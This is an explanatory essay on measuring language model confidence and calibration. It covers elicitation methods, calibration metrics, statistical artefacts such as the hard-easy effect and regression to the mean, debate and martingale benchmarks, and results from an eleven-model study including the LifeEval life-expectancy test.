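# Whether language model overconfidence persists under controlled conditions

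## Confidence, calibration and the purpose of controls

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can answer a question and give a probability that the answer is right, for instance "Canberra, 95%". This probability is useful for deciding which answers to check and which to act on, but only if it matches how often the model is right over many questions. For example, about 80% of the answers a model gives at 80% confidence should be right. Researchers call this match calibration. A model is overconfident on a set of questions when its average confidence is higher than its average accuracy.

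Language models are often more confident than they are accurate, but it is hard to tell why. Suppose a model averages 90% confidence on a test and answers 70% of the questions correctly. Its confidence may be a poor guide to its accuracy in general. Or the test may contain unusually tricky questions, and the model would be well calibrated on ordinary ones. Or the measurement may be wrong, because the prompt encouraged high numbers or the answer key contains mistakes. Any of these could produce the same 20-point gap. Controls hold the questions and the measurement steady, or vary them deliberately, so that any remaining gap can reasonably be attributed to the model.

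Psychologists had this dispute about people long before language models existed. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argued that much of the apparent human bias on general-knowledge quizzes came from how researchers chose the questions and analysed the answers. The same concern applies to studies of whether models revise their confidence properly when given new evidence, because these studies compare two confidence readings, either of which can be inaccurate.

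### Three ways to obtain a model's confidence

The most obvious way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, make a typical request, for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". The probability in the reply is the model's stated confidence. Other researchers ask for it in a separate message after the model has answered. On multiple-choice questions, researchers can ask for a probability for every option, and Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, rescale the probabilities when they don't add up to one. Models can also state their confidence in words such as "probably", which researchers then have to convert into numbers.

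Researchers can measure a model's confidence from its token probabilities, without asking how confident it is. The model's output layer assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, take the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescale them to sum to one. For longer answers, researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that an answer does not score low just because it is long. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.6. In a hybrid method, the researcher shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability of "true".

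The remaining method is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in its output, and count how often each answer appears. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) defines this kind of confidence as the share of samples that match the most frequent answer, so if seven of ten samples are "Canberra", confidence is 70%. Free-text answers must first be grouped by meaning. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use a language model to group them, and in their main experiments it is the same model that wrote the answers.

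These methods can give different results for the same answer because they measure different things. A token probability is the chance that particular words come next, so if a correct answer has several accepted spellings, its probability is split among them. It also depends on the preceding text. Michael and colleagues describe a bad case in which a model writes out its reasoning and ends with "therefore the answer should be C", after which the letter C is almost bound to follow, however weak the reasoning was.

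Matta and colleagues explain that agreement among samples measures how much the output varies, so using it to measure confidence means assuming that this variation reflects uncertainty about the answer. A model that repeats the same misconception every time scores 100%. Using stated confidence instead means assuming that the model has some usable information about its own reliability and can turn it into a number. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that training a model to satisfy users can degrade its token probabilities, in which case its stated confidence may be better calibrated than those probabilities.

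"The model's confidence" can refer to several quantities, and a finding about one may not hold for another. Stated confidence is practical to use because users can see it and researchers can get it from any model. By contrast, Michael and colleagues could not obtain usable token probabilities from DeepSeek's models or from OpenAI's o3.

### Measuring the gap

If a model gives ten answers, each at 90% confidence, and seven are right, its average confidence is 90% and its accuracy is 70%. Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, which here is 20 percentage points. A negative difference would be underconfidence.

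The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Here each right answer contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one contributes 0.9² = 0.81. With seven right and three wrong, the score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25. Lower is better, and 0.25 is not good, because a model with no knowledge of the subject would get the same score by giving 50% to every answer.

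Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. It then averages the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. All ten answers in the example fall into one bin, so the ECE is that bin's difference, 0.20.

Discrimination is whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones, which none of these measures shows. It is usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which Steyvers and colleagues describe as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. If ties count as half, a value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

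The table applies the measures to four imaginary models. All of them get the same seven answers right and the same three wrong, and only their confidence differs.

| Confidence given | Overconfidence (points) | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | +20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 50% on every answer | −20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
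| 95% on the right answers, 85% on the wrong ones | +22 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 1.0 |

The model at 90% is overconfident and the model at 50% is underconfident, but they have the same ECE because ECE ignores the sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score doesn't separate overconfidence from underconfidence here either. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works out the case in which a model gives every answer the same confidence q and has accuracy a. The Brier score is then a(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q² = a(1 − a) + (q − a)². The squared term on the right, (q − a)², is the penalty for miscalibration, and it is the same whether q is too high or too low by the same amount.

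The signed difference has the opposite fault, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out. If the answers given at 90% are pooled with those given at 50%, average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so measured overconfidence is zero even though ECE is 0.20. Establishing overconfidence therefore requires both the signed difference and a comparison of accuracy with confidence at each confidence level. The standard way to show this comparison is a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence, with overconfident bins below the diagonal.

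The model at 70% is perfectly calibrated but of little use to somebody deciding which answers to check, because it gives the three wrong answers the same confidence as the seven right ones. The model in the last row is badly overconfident, but it gives every right answer higher confidence than any wrong one, and a user who knew this pattern could discard everything below 90%. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes knowing the average error rate from knowing which answers are wrong. In the paper's simulation of well-calibrated confidence with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would mean discarding 52% of the correct ones.

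ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With a single bin from 80% to 100%, the last row's ECE would be 0.22 instead of 0.29. Ten answers are far too few to test calibration. If each answer a model gave at 90% confidence had an independent 90% chance of being right, the model would still get seven or fewer out of ten right about 7% of the time.

### Three things that "overconfidence" can mean

The 20 points in the example combine two ideas that psychologists prefer to separate. Moore and Healy (2008) found in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* that researchers had used "overconfidence" in three senses. Overestimation is thinking that one did better than one did, as when a student believes she got five questions out of ten right but got three. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high relative to others, as when a student thinks her score was the best in the class but half the class beat her.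 Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's belief is accurate, whatever that belief is. Their example is a hundred students who are each at least 90% sure they scored below five, when 20% of them scored above five.

The distinction matters because one form of overconfidence can occur without another. A person can overestimate her score on a hard test and still rank herself too low if she thinks everyone else found it easier.

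Most research on people, and much of the research on language models, measures confidence in one answer at a time. This cannot separate overestimation from overprecision. Moore and Healy give the example of asking whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Someone who answers "liqueur" with 95% confidence is in effect predicting their score on a one-question quiz, where the score can only be 1 or 0. Their confidence p determines both the expected score, p, and the variance, p(1 − p). Above 50%, raising p both raises the expected score and reduces the variance, so anyone who is too certain of their answer also expects too high a score.

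Overestimation and overprecision can be distinguished over a longer quiz. A student who passed may be convinced that she failed, in which case her estimate is too low and she is too certain of it. Asking her to predict her total score and to say how certain she is of that prediction measures the two separately. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their own tests of language models cannot separate them, because the tests ask about single items. Measuring overplacement requires different data, since it involves a judgement about other people or other models and a record of how they did.

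### What else can produce a gap

Question difficulty is the most familiar rival explanation. When questions get harder, accuracy falls, and if confidence falls by less, a gap opens between them. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect. Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, warned that some common analyses confuse psychological effects with statistical ones that are inevitable whenever judgements are imperfect. Researchers can control for difficulty by varying it while keeping the task the same, for example by asking for the same kind of numerical prediction each time and changing only how close the guess must be to count as correct.

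Comparisons between models also have to account for differences in accuracy. If two models give 90% confidence to every answer, but one is right 70% of the time and the other 85%, their ECEs are 0.20 and 0.05, even though they assign confidence in the same way. Yang and colleagues therefore compare models on the questions that both got right or both got wrong, or reweight the answers until the accuracies match.

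Selection is a separate problem from difficulty, although hard tests often involve both. Someone who relies on a rule of thumb that works for most pairs of countries will look overconfident on a quiz made up of the exceptions. At the extreme, as Matta and colleagues note, if only the wrong answers are kept from a perfectly calibrated set, any confidence above zero is too high. Some benchmarks deliberately favor questions that models get wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) rejected candidate questions that leading models could already answer, so a large gap between confidence and accuracy on it is weak evidence about confidence on the questions people ordinarily ask. Researchers can control for selection with representative sampling, in which they first define a domain and then draw questions from it without looking at how anyone performs on them.

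The wording of the request can also affect the confidence a model reports. A prompt may ask for a probability or a rating, before or after the answer, with or without a warning about mistakes. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites broad evaluations in which prompts had large effects and no method of asking was best in every case. Researchers can repeat the test with several wordings, preferably keeping the answer fixed. If the answer and the confidence both change with the prompt, researchers can't tell which one changed the gap between confidence and accuracy.

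Disputed answer keys are easy to overlook. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the exam just mentioned. In one technique, a language model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each token. The question asked how often the second model should accept tokens when the two models are identical. The key's answer was less than always, because of small numerical differences in the hardware. The reviewers corrected it to always, as the theory requires. Under the original key, a model that gave the correct answer with 95% confidence would have been marked confidently wrong.

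Errors in an answer key can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. If one answer in ten in the key is wrong, and the model's mistakes never match those wrong answers, a perfectly calibrated model at 90% confidence will appear to be right only 81% of the time. Experts can correct this by checking the key, provided they set aside the questions they cannot settle. Questions constructed to have a known answer avoid the problem.

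The last rival explanation is an assigned role. A model told to argue for one side, or to answer as a distinguished specialist, may report high confidence because the role calls for it, and might give a different number under a neutral request. Researchers can control for this by removing the role, switching sides, or asking for the probability separately from the answer given in the role. They also need to control for attribution, because a model may rate its own answer differently from an identical one that the prompt attributes to the user. Kim and Kang do this in one test by supplying answers without telling the model who wrote them.

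## What a well-calibrated reasoner cannot do

Probability theory limits what a calibrated reasoner can report, and some of these limits can be checked without an answer key. If a model breaks one by more than chance would explain, its confidence is miscalibrated. Probability theory also shows that some patterns resembling overconfidence appear in unbiased reasoners, so those patterns are weak evidence of overconfidence.

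### Noise and the hard-easy effect

Suppose a model is right on 40% of a hard set of questions and 90% of an easy set of the same size, for 65% overall. It can only partly distinguish hard questions from easy ones, so its average confidence on each set is halfway between 65% and its accuracy on that set, or 52.5% on the hard set and 77.5% on the easy one. The model is overconfident by 12.5 points on the hard set, underconfident by the same amount on the easy set, and neither overall. More generally, if confidence covers a fraction k of the distance from the overall average m to a set's accuracy a, overconfidence on that set is (1 − k)(m − a). When k is below 1, this is positive for sets harder than average and negative for easier ones.

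A perfectly calibrated model can produce these numbers. Suppose it correctly identifies which set a question comes from about 85% of the time. The questions it classifies as hard include some easy ones, and it answers about 47% of that group correctly. It answers about 83% of the questions it classifies as easy correctly. If it reports exactly 47% and 83%, its confidence is correct at both levels. But on the questions that are actually hard, it reports 47% about 85% of the time and 83% otherwise, for an average of about 52.5%. A researcher who sorts the answers by difficulty will therefore find a hard-easy effect, even though sorting them by confidence shows no error.

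*Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) uses random error to resolve a similar conflict in research on people. Studies of how people revise their opinions had found their probabilities too cautious, while calibration studies had found them too confident. The revision studies looked at what people report when the objective probability is, say, 95%, and the calibration studies looked at how often people are right when they report 95%. If each report is an accurate judgement plus random error, the same data can produce both findings. Near the top of the scale, errors have more room to go down than up, so the average report falls short of 95%. But the reports of 95% include some less certain judgements that error pushed upwards, so fewer than 95% of them are right.

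Juslin and colleagues describe another artefact, which comes from how overconfidence is calculated. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so plotting it against accuracy puts the same measurement on both axes. In their example, four groups all have true accuracy and confidence of 75%. If two groups score 80% by luck and the other two score 70%, the first two look underconfident by five points and the others overconfident by five. This produces a perfect negative correlation between overconfidence and accuracy, even though no group is biased. In data from their own laboratory, the slope of overconfidence on accuracy was −0.63. After they corrected for this dependency and for errors at the ends of the scale, it was −0.20, with a margin of error that included zero.

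Harvey (1997) objected that those who attribute overconfidence to regression to the mean seem to use the word differently from the psychologists who set out to explain it. The objection has some force, because such noise explains why overconfidence rises with difficulty but leaves average overconfidence at zero. Overconfidence across a representative range of questions, or on easy questions, needs another explanation. Juslin and colleagues similarly proposed that a real bias should appear at most levels of accuracy. In their review of two-option quizzes, they found no study with representative questions that had both accuracy above 75% and significant overconfidence. Average confidence was 73% both on representative questions and on questions selected in other ways, but accuracy was 72% on the representative questions and 64% on the others.

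Michael and colleagues expect language models to show the hard-easy effect too if their confidence, like people's, is a noisy signal of accuracy. Finding the effect in a model is therefore unsurprising, but its size and any overconfidence that remains on easy questions are informative.

High confidence on wrong answers does not by itself show that a model is overconfident. A calibrated model that gives 90% confidence to each of 1,000 answers still gets about 100 of them wrong. The model is overconfident if it gets substantially more than 100 wrong.

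### Contests with exactly one winner

Suppose each side in a debate without draws estimates its own chance of winning. If both sides are calibrated, each side's average estimate over many debates equals the share of debates it wins. The two shares add up to 100%, so the average estimate over both sides is 50%.

If both sides of a debate are calibrated, their estimates of winning average 50% over many debates, whatever private information each side has. A debater should lower its estimate when it has evidence that it prepared badly and raise it when it has an argument the opponent cannot answer, but its calibrated estimates will still average out to its actual rate of winning. The sides need not be equally good. If A wins 70% of the debates, calibrated estimates average 70% for A and 30% for B. A strong model can therefore average more than 50% without being overconfident, and the 50% rule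 applies to both sides pooled. It applies to a single model when that model debates copies of itself and the estimates from both sides are counted.

Exactly half of the participants win in any set of two-sided debates, however biased the judge. Researchers can therefore measure pooled overconfidence by subtracting 50% from the participants' average estimate of their own chance of winning, without knowing who deserved to win. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) uses 50% as its baseline for this reason.

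### How often both sides can be confident

If two rivals each claim a 75% chance of winning the same debate, their estimates add up to 150%. Prasad and Nguyen call this "a logical impossibility", which is right if both rivals have the same information and use it properly. If A's chance of winning given that information is 60%, then B's is 40%, and the two estimates must sum to 100%. Calibrated rivals with different information can both claim 75% in the same debate, but they cannot do so too often.

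Burdzy and Pitman (2019), in *Bounds on the Probability of Radically Different Opinions*, consider two experts who start from the same probabilities, receive different information and then judge the same event. One of their inequalities gives the limit. Choose a level x of one half or more. Let a be the share of contests in which side A claims at least x, b the share in which side B does, and q the share in which both do. Applied to contests, the inequality is

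q ≤ (1 − x)(a + b).

Counting losses gives an upper bound on q, the fraction of contests in which both sides claim at least an x chance of winning. A calibrated side loses at most a fraction 1 − x of the contests in which it makes that claim. If both sides are calibrated and make the claim in fractions a and b of all contests, the losses that follow their claims amount to at most (1 − x)(a + b) of all contests. Exactly one side loses each contest in which both make the claim, so q cannot exceed (1 − x)(a + b).

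The sum a + b counts the contests with two claims twice. At least one side makes the claim in a + b − q of the contests, and this cannot be more than all of them, so a + b ≤ 1 + q. Substituting gives q ≤ (1 − x)(1 + q), which rearranges to

q ≤ (1 − x)/x.

| Both sides claim at least | Largest possible share of contests |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 60% | 67% |
| 75% | 33% |
| 90% | 11% |
| 95% | 5% |

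Calibrated rivals can reach the ceiling. Suppose x = 75% and A and B meet in 300 contests. In 100 of them, both say 75% and each wins 50. In another 100, A knows it has lost and says 0%, while B says 75%. In the last 100, the roles are reversed. A therefore says 75% in 200 contests and wins exactly 75% of them, 50 from the first group and 100 from the last. The same is true of B, and each side's estimates average 50% over the 300 contests, as they must.

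The ceiling is lower for rivals whose information has a simpler form. *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions* (2023) describes two agents who start at 50% and each receive a two-valued signal that is right with probability r, and it limits how often each kind of disagreement can occur to 1 − r. If each side of a debate can say only 75% or 25%, both can say 75% in at most a quarter of debates. The counting argument gives the same figure, because each side says 75% half the time.

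One third is the safer benchmark for language models because nobody knows what form their information takes. In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, each model bets after writing its own speech and before seeing its opponent's speech for that round, so the two sides do have different information. Over 60 independent debates, a calibrated pair at this one-third ceiling would both claim 75% about 20 times, and 27 times by chance would not be very surprising. Debates where both sides merely exceed 50% are much weaker evidence of overconfidence, since a calibrated pair could both claim 51% in 96% of debates.

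Making the estimates public should tighten the limit. Under Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem, two people cannot disagree about the probability of an event if they start from the same probabilities and their current estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. *A Belief-Based Characterization of Reduced-Form Auctions* (2023) extends the theorem to contests with any number of players, whose estimates of winning must then sum to 100%. If a debater puts its chance of winning at 75% and learns that its equally well-informed opponent also claims 75%, it has evidence against its own estimate, and at least one of them should revise.

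Two calibrated experts with different information can give very different probabilities for the same event. *Contradictory Predictions* (Burdzy and Pal, 2019) proves that their probabilities can be at least 90 points apart in up to 18% of cases. They can be 50 points apart in every case, because one expert may know nothing and always say 50% while the other always knows the outcome. A wide difference between two models is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration unless it is extreme and frequent.

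### Weighing an adviser's answer

Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer to a two-option question, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the model's new confidence. Out of 1,000 such questions, the model is right on 800 and wrong on 200. The adviser wrongly contradicts it on 30% of the 800, which is 240, and rightly contradicts it on 70% of the 200, which is 140. The model is therefore right in 240 of the 380 disagreements, so its confidence should fall to 240/380, or about 63%.

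On two-option questions, an adviser who is right 50% of the time does no better than a coin flip, so their opinion should not change the model's confidence. The adviser contradicts the model on 400 of the questions the model got right and 100 of those it got wrong, which leaves the model's confidence at 80%. With four options, an adviser is uninformative at 25% accuracy.

If the 70% adviser agrees instead, confidence should rise to 560/620, or about 90%. Disagreement lowers confidence by 17 points and agreement raises it by only 10, although the adviser is equally reliable in both cases. The two changes are the same size when measured in odds, the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. The model starts at odds of 4 to 1, which disagreement divides by 7/3 and agreement multiplies by 7/3. A model that shifts its confidence by more percentage points after criticism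 than after support is therefore not necessarily making a mistake. By the same rule, the model should change its answer only if its original confidence was below 70%, the adviser's accuracy.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) compares models with an "ideal observer" that follows this calculation. The adviser in the experiments is fictitious, so the researchers can choose its answer and stated accuracy.

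The benchmark assumes that the model should accept the adviser's stated accuracy and that the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's. The prompt gives some reason to doubt this independence, because it describes the adviser as another language model trained on the same dataset. Suppose the adviser is right on 75% of the questions the model gets right but on only half of those it gets wrong. Its overall accuracy is still 70%, but its disagreement should lower the model's confidence to 67% instead of 63%. A small departure from the benchmark might therefore reflect a sensible guess about shared mistakes. Such a guess could not justify a fall in confidence when the adviser's accuracy is at chance and its answers are unrelated to the truth.

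### The martingale property

Before the adviser speaks, the model in this example can calculate how its confidence might change. There is a 62% chance that the adviser agrees and the model's confidence rises to about 90%, and a 38% chance that the adviser disagrees and it falls to about 63%. The average of these two confidence levels, weighted by their chances, is exactly 80%, the model's current confidence.

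By the martingale property, a rational reasoner's present belief equals the average of its possible future beliefs, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. This follows from the basic rule that averaging the probability of an event over all the evidence that might arrive returns the original probability. Intuitively, a reasoner who expected to be more confident tomorrow would have reason to be more confident today.

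The property allows large changes of belief, and it allows one direction to be more likely than the other. In the example, a rise is more likely, but a fall would be larger. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) applies the property to medicine. After a doctor has taken a test result into account, the estimated risk should not systematically keep drifting in the same direction. Likewise, when a model reasons without new evidence, its average confidence in a given answer should not rise just because it has written more.

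The property applies only to the probability of a fixed claim. If a reasoner starts at 50% between two options and hears from an adviser who is right 70% of the time, it will end at 70% for whichever option the adviser chose. Its confidence in its favourite answer always rises by 20 points, even though it has updated correctly. To avoid this effect, Kumaran and colleagues track the model's confidence in the option it chose first, even if it later switches.

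The reasoner must also have had reason to expect the kind of evidence it receives. If someone who already knows the outcome picks the evidence, beliefs can move predictably towards the truth even if the reasoning is sound. In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, Jenkins and Cardei (2026) gave models evidence on forecasting questions in stages. Forecasts improved about four times as fast when the language model that wrote the evidence knew the outcome as when it did not. Jenkins and Cardei could not fully separate the effect of biased selection from that of more informative evidence.

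Satisfying the martingale property doesn't make a reasoner calibrated. A model that always assigns 90% probability to its answers, regardless of new evidence, satisfies the property even if only half of those answers are right.

### Testing the property by regression

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a test that needs no answer key. They collect a model's belief before and after it reasons about each of many questions, and fit the line

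change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × prior belief.

The slope β₁, called the Martingale Score, should be zero for a rational reasoner because the prior belief should not predict the change in belief.

A positive slope means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a slope of 0.2 and no average change at 50%, a belief of 80% moves to 86% on average and a belief of 20% moves to 14%. With a slope of −0.2, the same beliefs would move to 74% and 26%. Akke, Yang and colleagues interpret a negative slope as overreaction, in which the reasoner lets new data override too much of what it already believed (*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, 2026).

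The slope can miss some violations. A model that adds five points to every belief, whatever the evidence, has a slope of zero but still breaks the rule, because its average change is five points. This shift would appear in the intercept β₀, so researchers who want to detect a general drift in confidence have to look at the average change as well as the slope.

Noise in the measurement of the prior is a more serious problem, because it pushes the slope downwards. Suppose a model's true belief is 80% and a noisy reading puts it at 85%. If the belief doesn't change, the next reading will be 80% on average, and the model will seem to have lost five points. If the first reading is too low, the belief will seem to rise. High measured priors therefore predict falls and low ones predict rises, even in a perfectly rational reasoner. This is the same regression to the mean that can produce the hard-easy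 effect.

Akke and colleagues calculate the size of the bias. If true beliefs have variance V across questions and independent reading errors have variance σ², a rational reasoner's measured slope approaches −σ²/(V + σ²) in a large sample. If the beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points and the errors have one of 10 points, the slope approaches −100/(400 + 100) = −0.2, so noise alone could produce the slope measured in the earlier example of overreaction.

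Because of this bias, a positive slope is stronger evidence than a negative one. Random reading errors can make a rational reasoner's slope positive only by chance, so a clearly positive slope is still evidence of entrenchment and probably understates it. A negative slope could reflect overreaction, noise or both, and a slope near zero could hide real entrenchment. These errors matter in practice because He and colleagues use a second language model as a judge to read beliefs from the text a model writes. The judge's readings correlated with those of two human evaluators at 0.88 and 0.72, which is good agreement but leaves room for noise.

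Akke and colleagues remove the bias by using a third reading, taken one step before the prior. They divide the covariance between this earlier reading and the change in belief by the covariance between the earlier reading and the prior. The error in the earlier reading is unrelated to the errors in the two later ones, so it cancels out on average. They tested the correction on 300 simulated runs of a perfectly rational agent, with noise added to its beliefs. The ordinary slope was −0.035, wrongly indicating overreaction, and the corrected slope was +0.002, indistinguishable from zero. The correction assumes that errors are independent from one reading to the next, which would be false if a judge misread a model's style in the same way every time.

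Economists use a companion test that compares how much beliefs move with how much their uncertainty falls. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) derives it from the martingale property, following work by Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin. Movement is the squared change in belief, and the uncertainty of a belief p is p(1 − p). For a rational reasoner, the average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty. In the adviser example, both are about 0.017. More movement than that suggests overreaction, as when a model swings back and forth without becoming more certain. Noise inflates this measure too, by 2σ² at every step, so noisy measurement can make a rational reasoner fail both tests in the same direction.

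## Question-answering tests with difficulty or wording held fixed

Language models often report high confidence regardless of their accuracy. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), five models attempted 10,000 reasoning problems, and most of the average confidence figures exceeded 90%, even though accuracy varied considerably between models. Researchers can test how much the choice of problems or the form of the request contributes to the gap between confidence and accuracy by varying one and holding the other fixed.

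### Eleven models on six question sets

Michael and colleagues preregistered their analysis plan and tested 11 models on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%, so the models were overconfident by 9 percentage points on average. Five of them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, are reasoning models, trained to write out extended working before they answer. The other six, which the study calls chat models, are Claude Haiku 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

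BoolQ has true-or-false trivia questions, and SciQ has science questions with four options. LSAT-AR contains logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, and SAT-EN contains reading questions from a college entrance exam. HaluEval supplies an answer, which is deliberately wrong about half the time, and the model only has to estimate how likely that answer is to be right. LifeEval, which the researchers designed, has questions about how long people will live.

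| Question set | Questions kept | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence, reasoning models | Overconfidence, chat models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 2,503 of 3,270 | 92% | 82% | +8 | +12 |
| SciQ | 995 of 1,000 | 91% | 96% | −6 | −4 |
| LSAT-AR | 86 of 230 | 84% | 59% | +11 | +37 |
| SAT-EN | 173 of 206 | 82% | 94% | −13 | −12 |
| HaluEval | 1,790 of 2,000 | 69% | 52% | +14 | +19 |
| LifeEval | 751 of 808 | 61% | 53% | −1 | +14 |

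The figures in the table are averages of the results Michael and colleagues give for each model. Weighted by the number of questions, they come to 81% confidence and 72% accuracy. Both are lower than the headline figures, but the gap is still 9 points. Weighting the six sets equally would reduce it to 7 points. Results from SciQ and SAT-EN alone would suggest that language models are underconfident.

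The LSAT-AR results show how much difficulty matters even when all the models answer the same questions. DeepSeek-R1, o3 and the two Gemini models each got at least 95% of these puzzles right, and their confidence averaged 94%. The other seven models averaged 37% accuracy and 78% confidence. The two groups differed by 59 points in accuracy but only 16 in confidence.

The question sets differ in their prompts as well as their difficulty. On SciQ, SAT-EN and LSAT-AR, the models had to give a probability for every option, whereas on BoolQ they gave one figure for their own answer. Dividing probability among several options may encourage lower figures, which could explain part of the contrast between BoolQ and the two sets with underconfidence. The HaluEval prompt presented the supplied answers as the model's own earlier answers, and an experiment described below found that this alone can raise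 confidence.

The researchers kept only the questions that every model answered in a usable format, which removed nearly two thirds of LSAT-AR and left 86 questions. If models gave unusable responses more often on long, difficult puzzles, the remaining questions are easier than the full set and may understate the overconfidence, but responses can also be unusable for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Even with only 86 questions, a 41-point gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The researchers also discarded 54 responses that contained hedges such as "maybe". Dropping these favours a finding of overconfidence, but 54 is very few compared with the nearly 70,000 responses they analysed.

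### LifeEval and the effect of difficulty alone

In LifeEval, the model guesses a person's age at death from their sex and an age they have already reached. It also reports the probability that its guess is within a set radius (1, 5, 10 or 20 years) of the true age. A smaller radius makes the question harder without changing anything else about it.

Michael and colleagues work out the true probability from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration. For a guess of k and a radius of r, they add up the chances of dying at each age from k − r to k + r:

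true chance = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for i from k − r to k + r.

Here Sᵢ is the probability that someone of that sex who has reached the given age will live to age i, and qᵢ is the probability that a person who reaches age i dies at that age. For example, if about 3% of these people die at each of the ages 77, 78 and 79, a guess of 78 has about a 9% chance of being within one year.

This design avoids several of the problems with ordinary tests. There is no answer key to dispute, and nobody selected the questions for being tricky. Luck plays no part in the score either, because the researchers compare confidence with a known probability instead of with one person's actual age at death. (They had originally planned to score each guess as a hit or a miss.)

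At a radius of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%, so they were overconfident by about 25 points on the hardest questions. At 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%, so they were underconfident by about 12 points on the easiest. Confidence rose by 46 points between the two radii, a little over half the 82-point rise in the true chance.

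A calibrated reasoner that cannot tell hard questions from easy ones can show a hard-easy effect because of noise in its confidence. That explanation is weaker here because the radius is part of the question. A model that used the radius properly would report an average confidence close to the true chance at every radius.

Reasoning models came close to doing this, and chat models did not.

| LifeEval results | Reasoning models | Chat models |
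|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average score | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Rise in overconfidence per 10 points of difficulty | 1.7 points | 7.3 points |
| Correlation of confidence with true chance | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Confidence figures that are multiples of 5% | 61% | 91% |

The models scored almost the same because even the best possible guesses would average only 56.8%. Ten of the eleven scored between 53% and 55%, so the differences in calibration come almost entirely from differences in confidence. Claude Haiku 3 is the extreme case. It averaged 80% confidence, and its overconfidence rose by 10 points for every 10 points of difficulty, which means its confidence hardly changed with the radius.

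These results count against the claim that language models are overconfident in general. The five reasoning models had no average overconfidence on LifeEval, and o3 was not overconfident by more than 2 points on any of the six sets. On SAT-EN, it was underconfident by 22 points. But as a group, the reasoning models were overconfident by 8 points on BoolQ and 14 on HaluEval. The BoolQ questions are not very hard for these models, and all five scored between 83% and 86%. Such similar scores could mean that the models lack the same knowledge or that some answers in the key are wrong.

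The comparison also doesn't show that extended reasoning improves calibration. The reasoning models differ from the chat models in other ways, including size and training, and every model was prompted to reason briefly before answering LifeEval questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study classes as a chat model, adjusted its confidence to difficulty about as well as the reasoning models did. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites contrary evidence from Lacombe and colleagues, who found that letting models reason longer made them more overconfident, because accuracy fell sharply while confidence stayed high.

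Rounding cannot explain the LifeEval results. Rounding to the nearest 5% changes a figure by at most 2.5 points, raising some figures and lowering others, so it could not turn a 10% chance into 34% confidence.

A more serious concern is that a model may have memorised the life tables, which are public, and so recall a probability instead of estimating it. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to check all 8,261 responses for signs of specific values from the tables. It found strong signs in 22% of all responses, but in more than 70% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50% of those from o3. Removing every response with even weak signs leaves these three models with 35 to 45 responses each, too few to show how they would perform without the tables.

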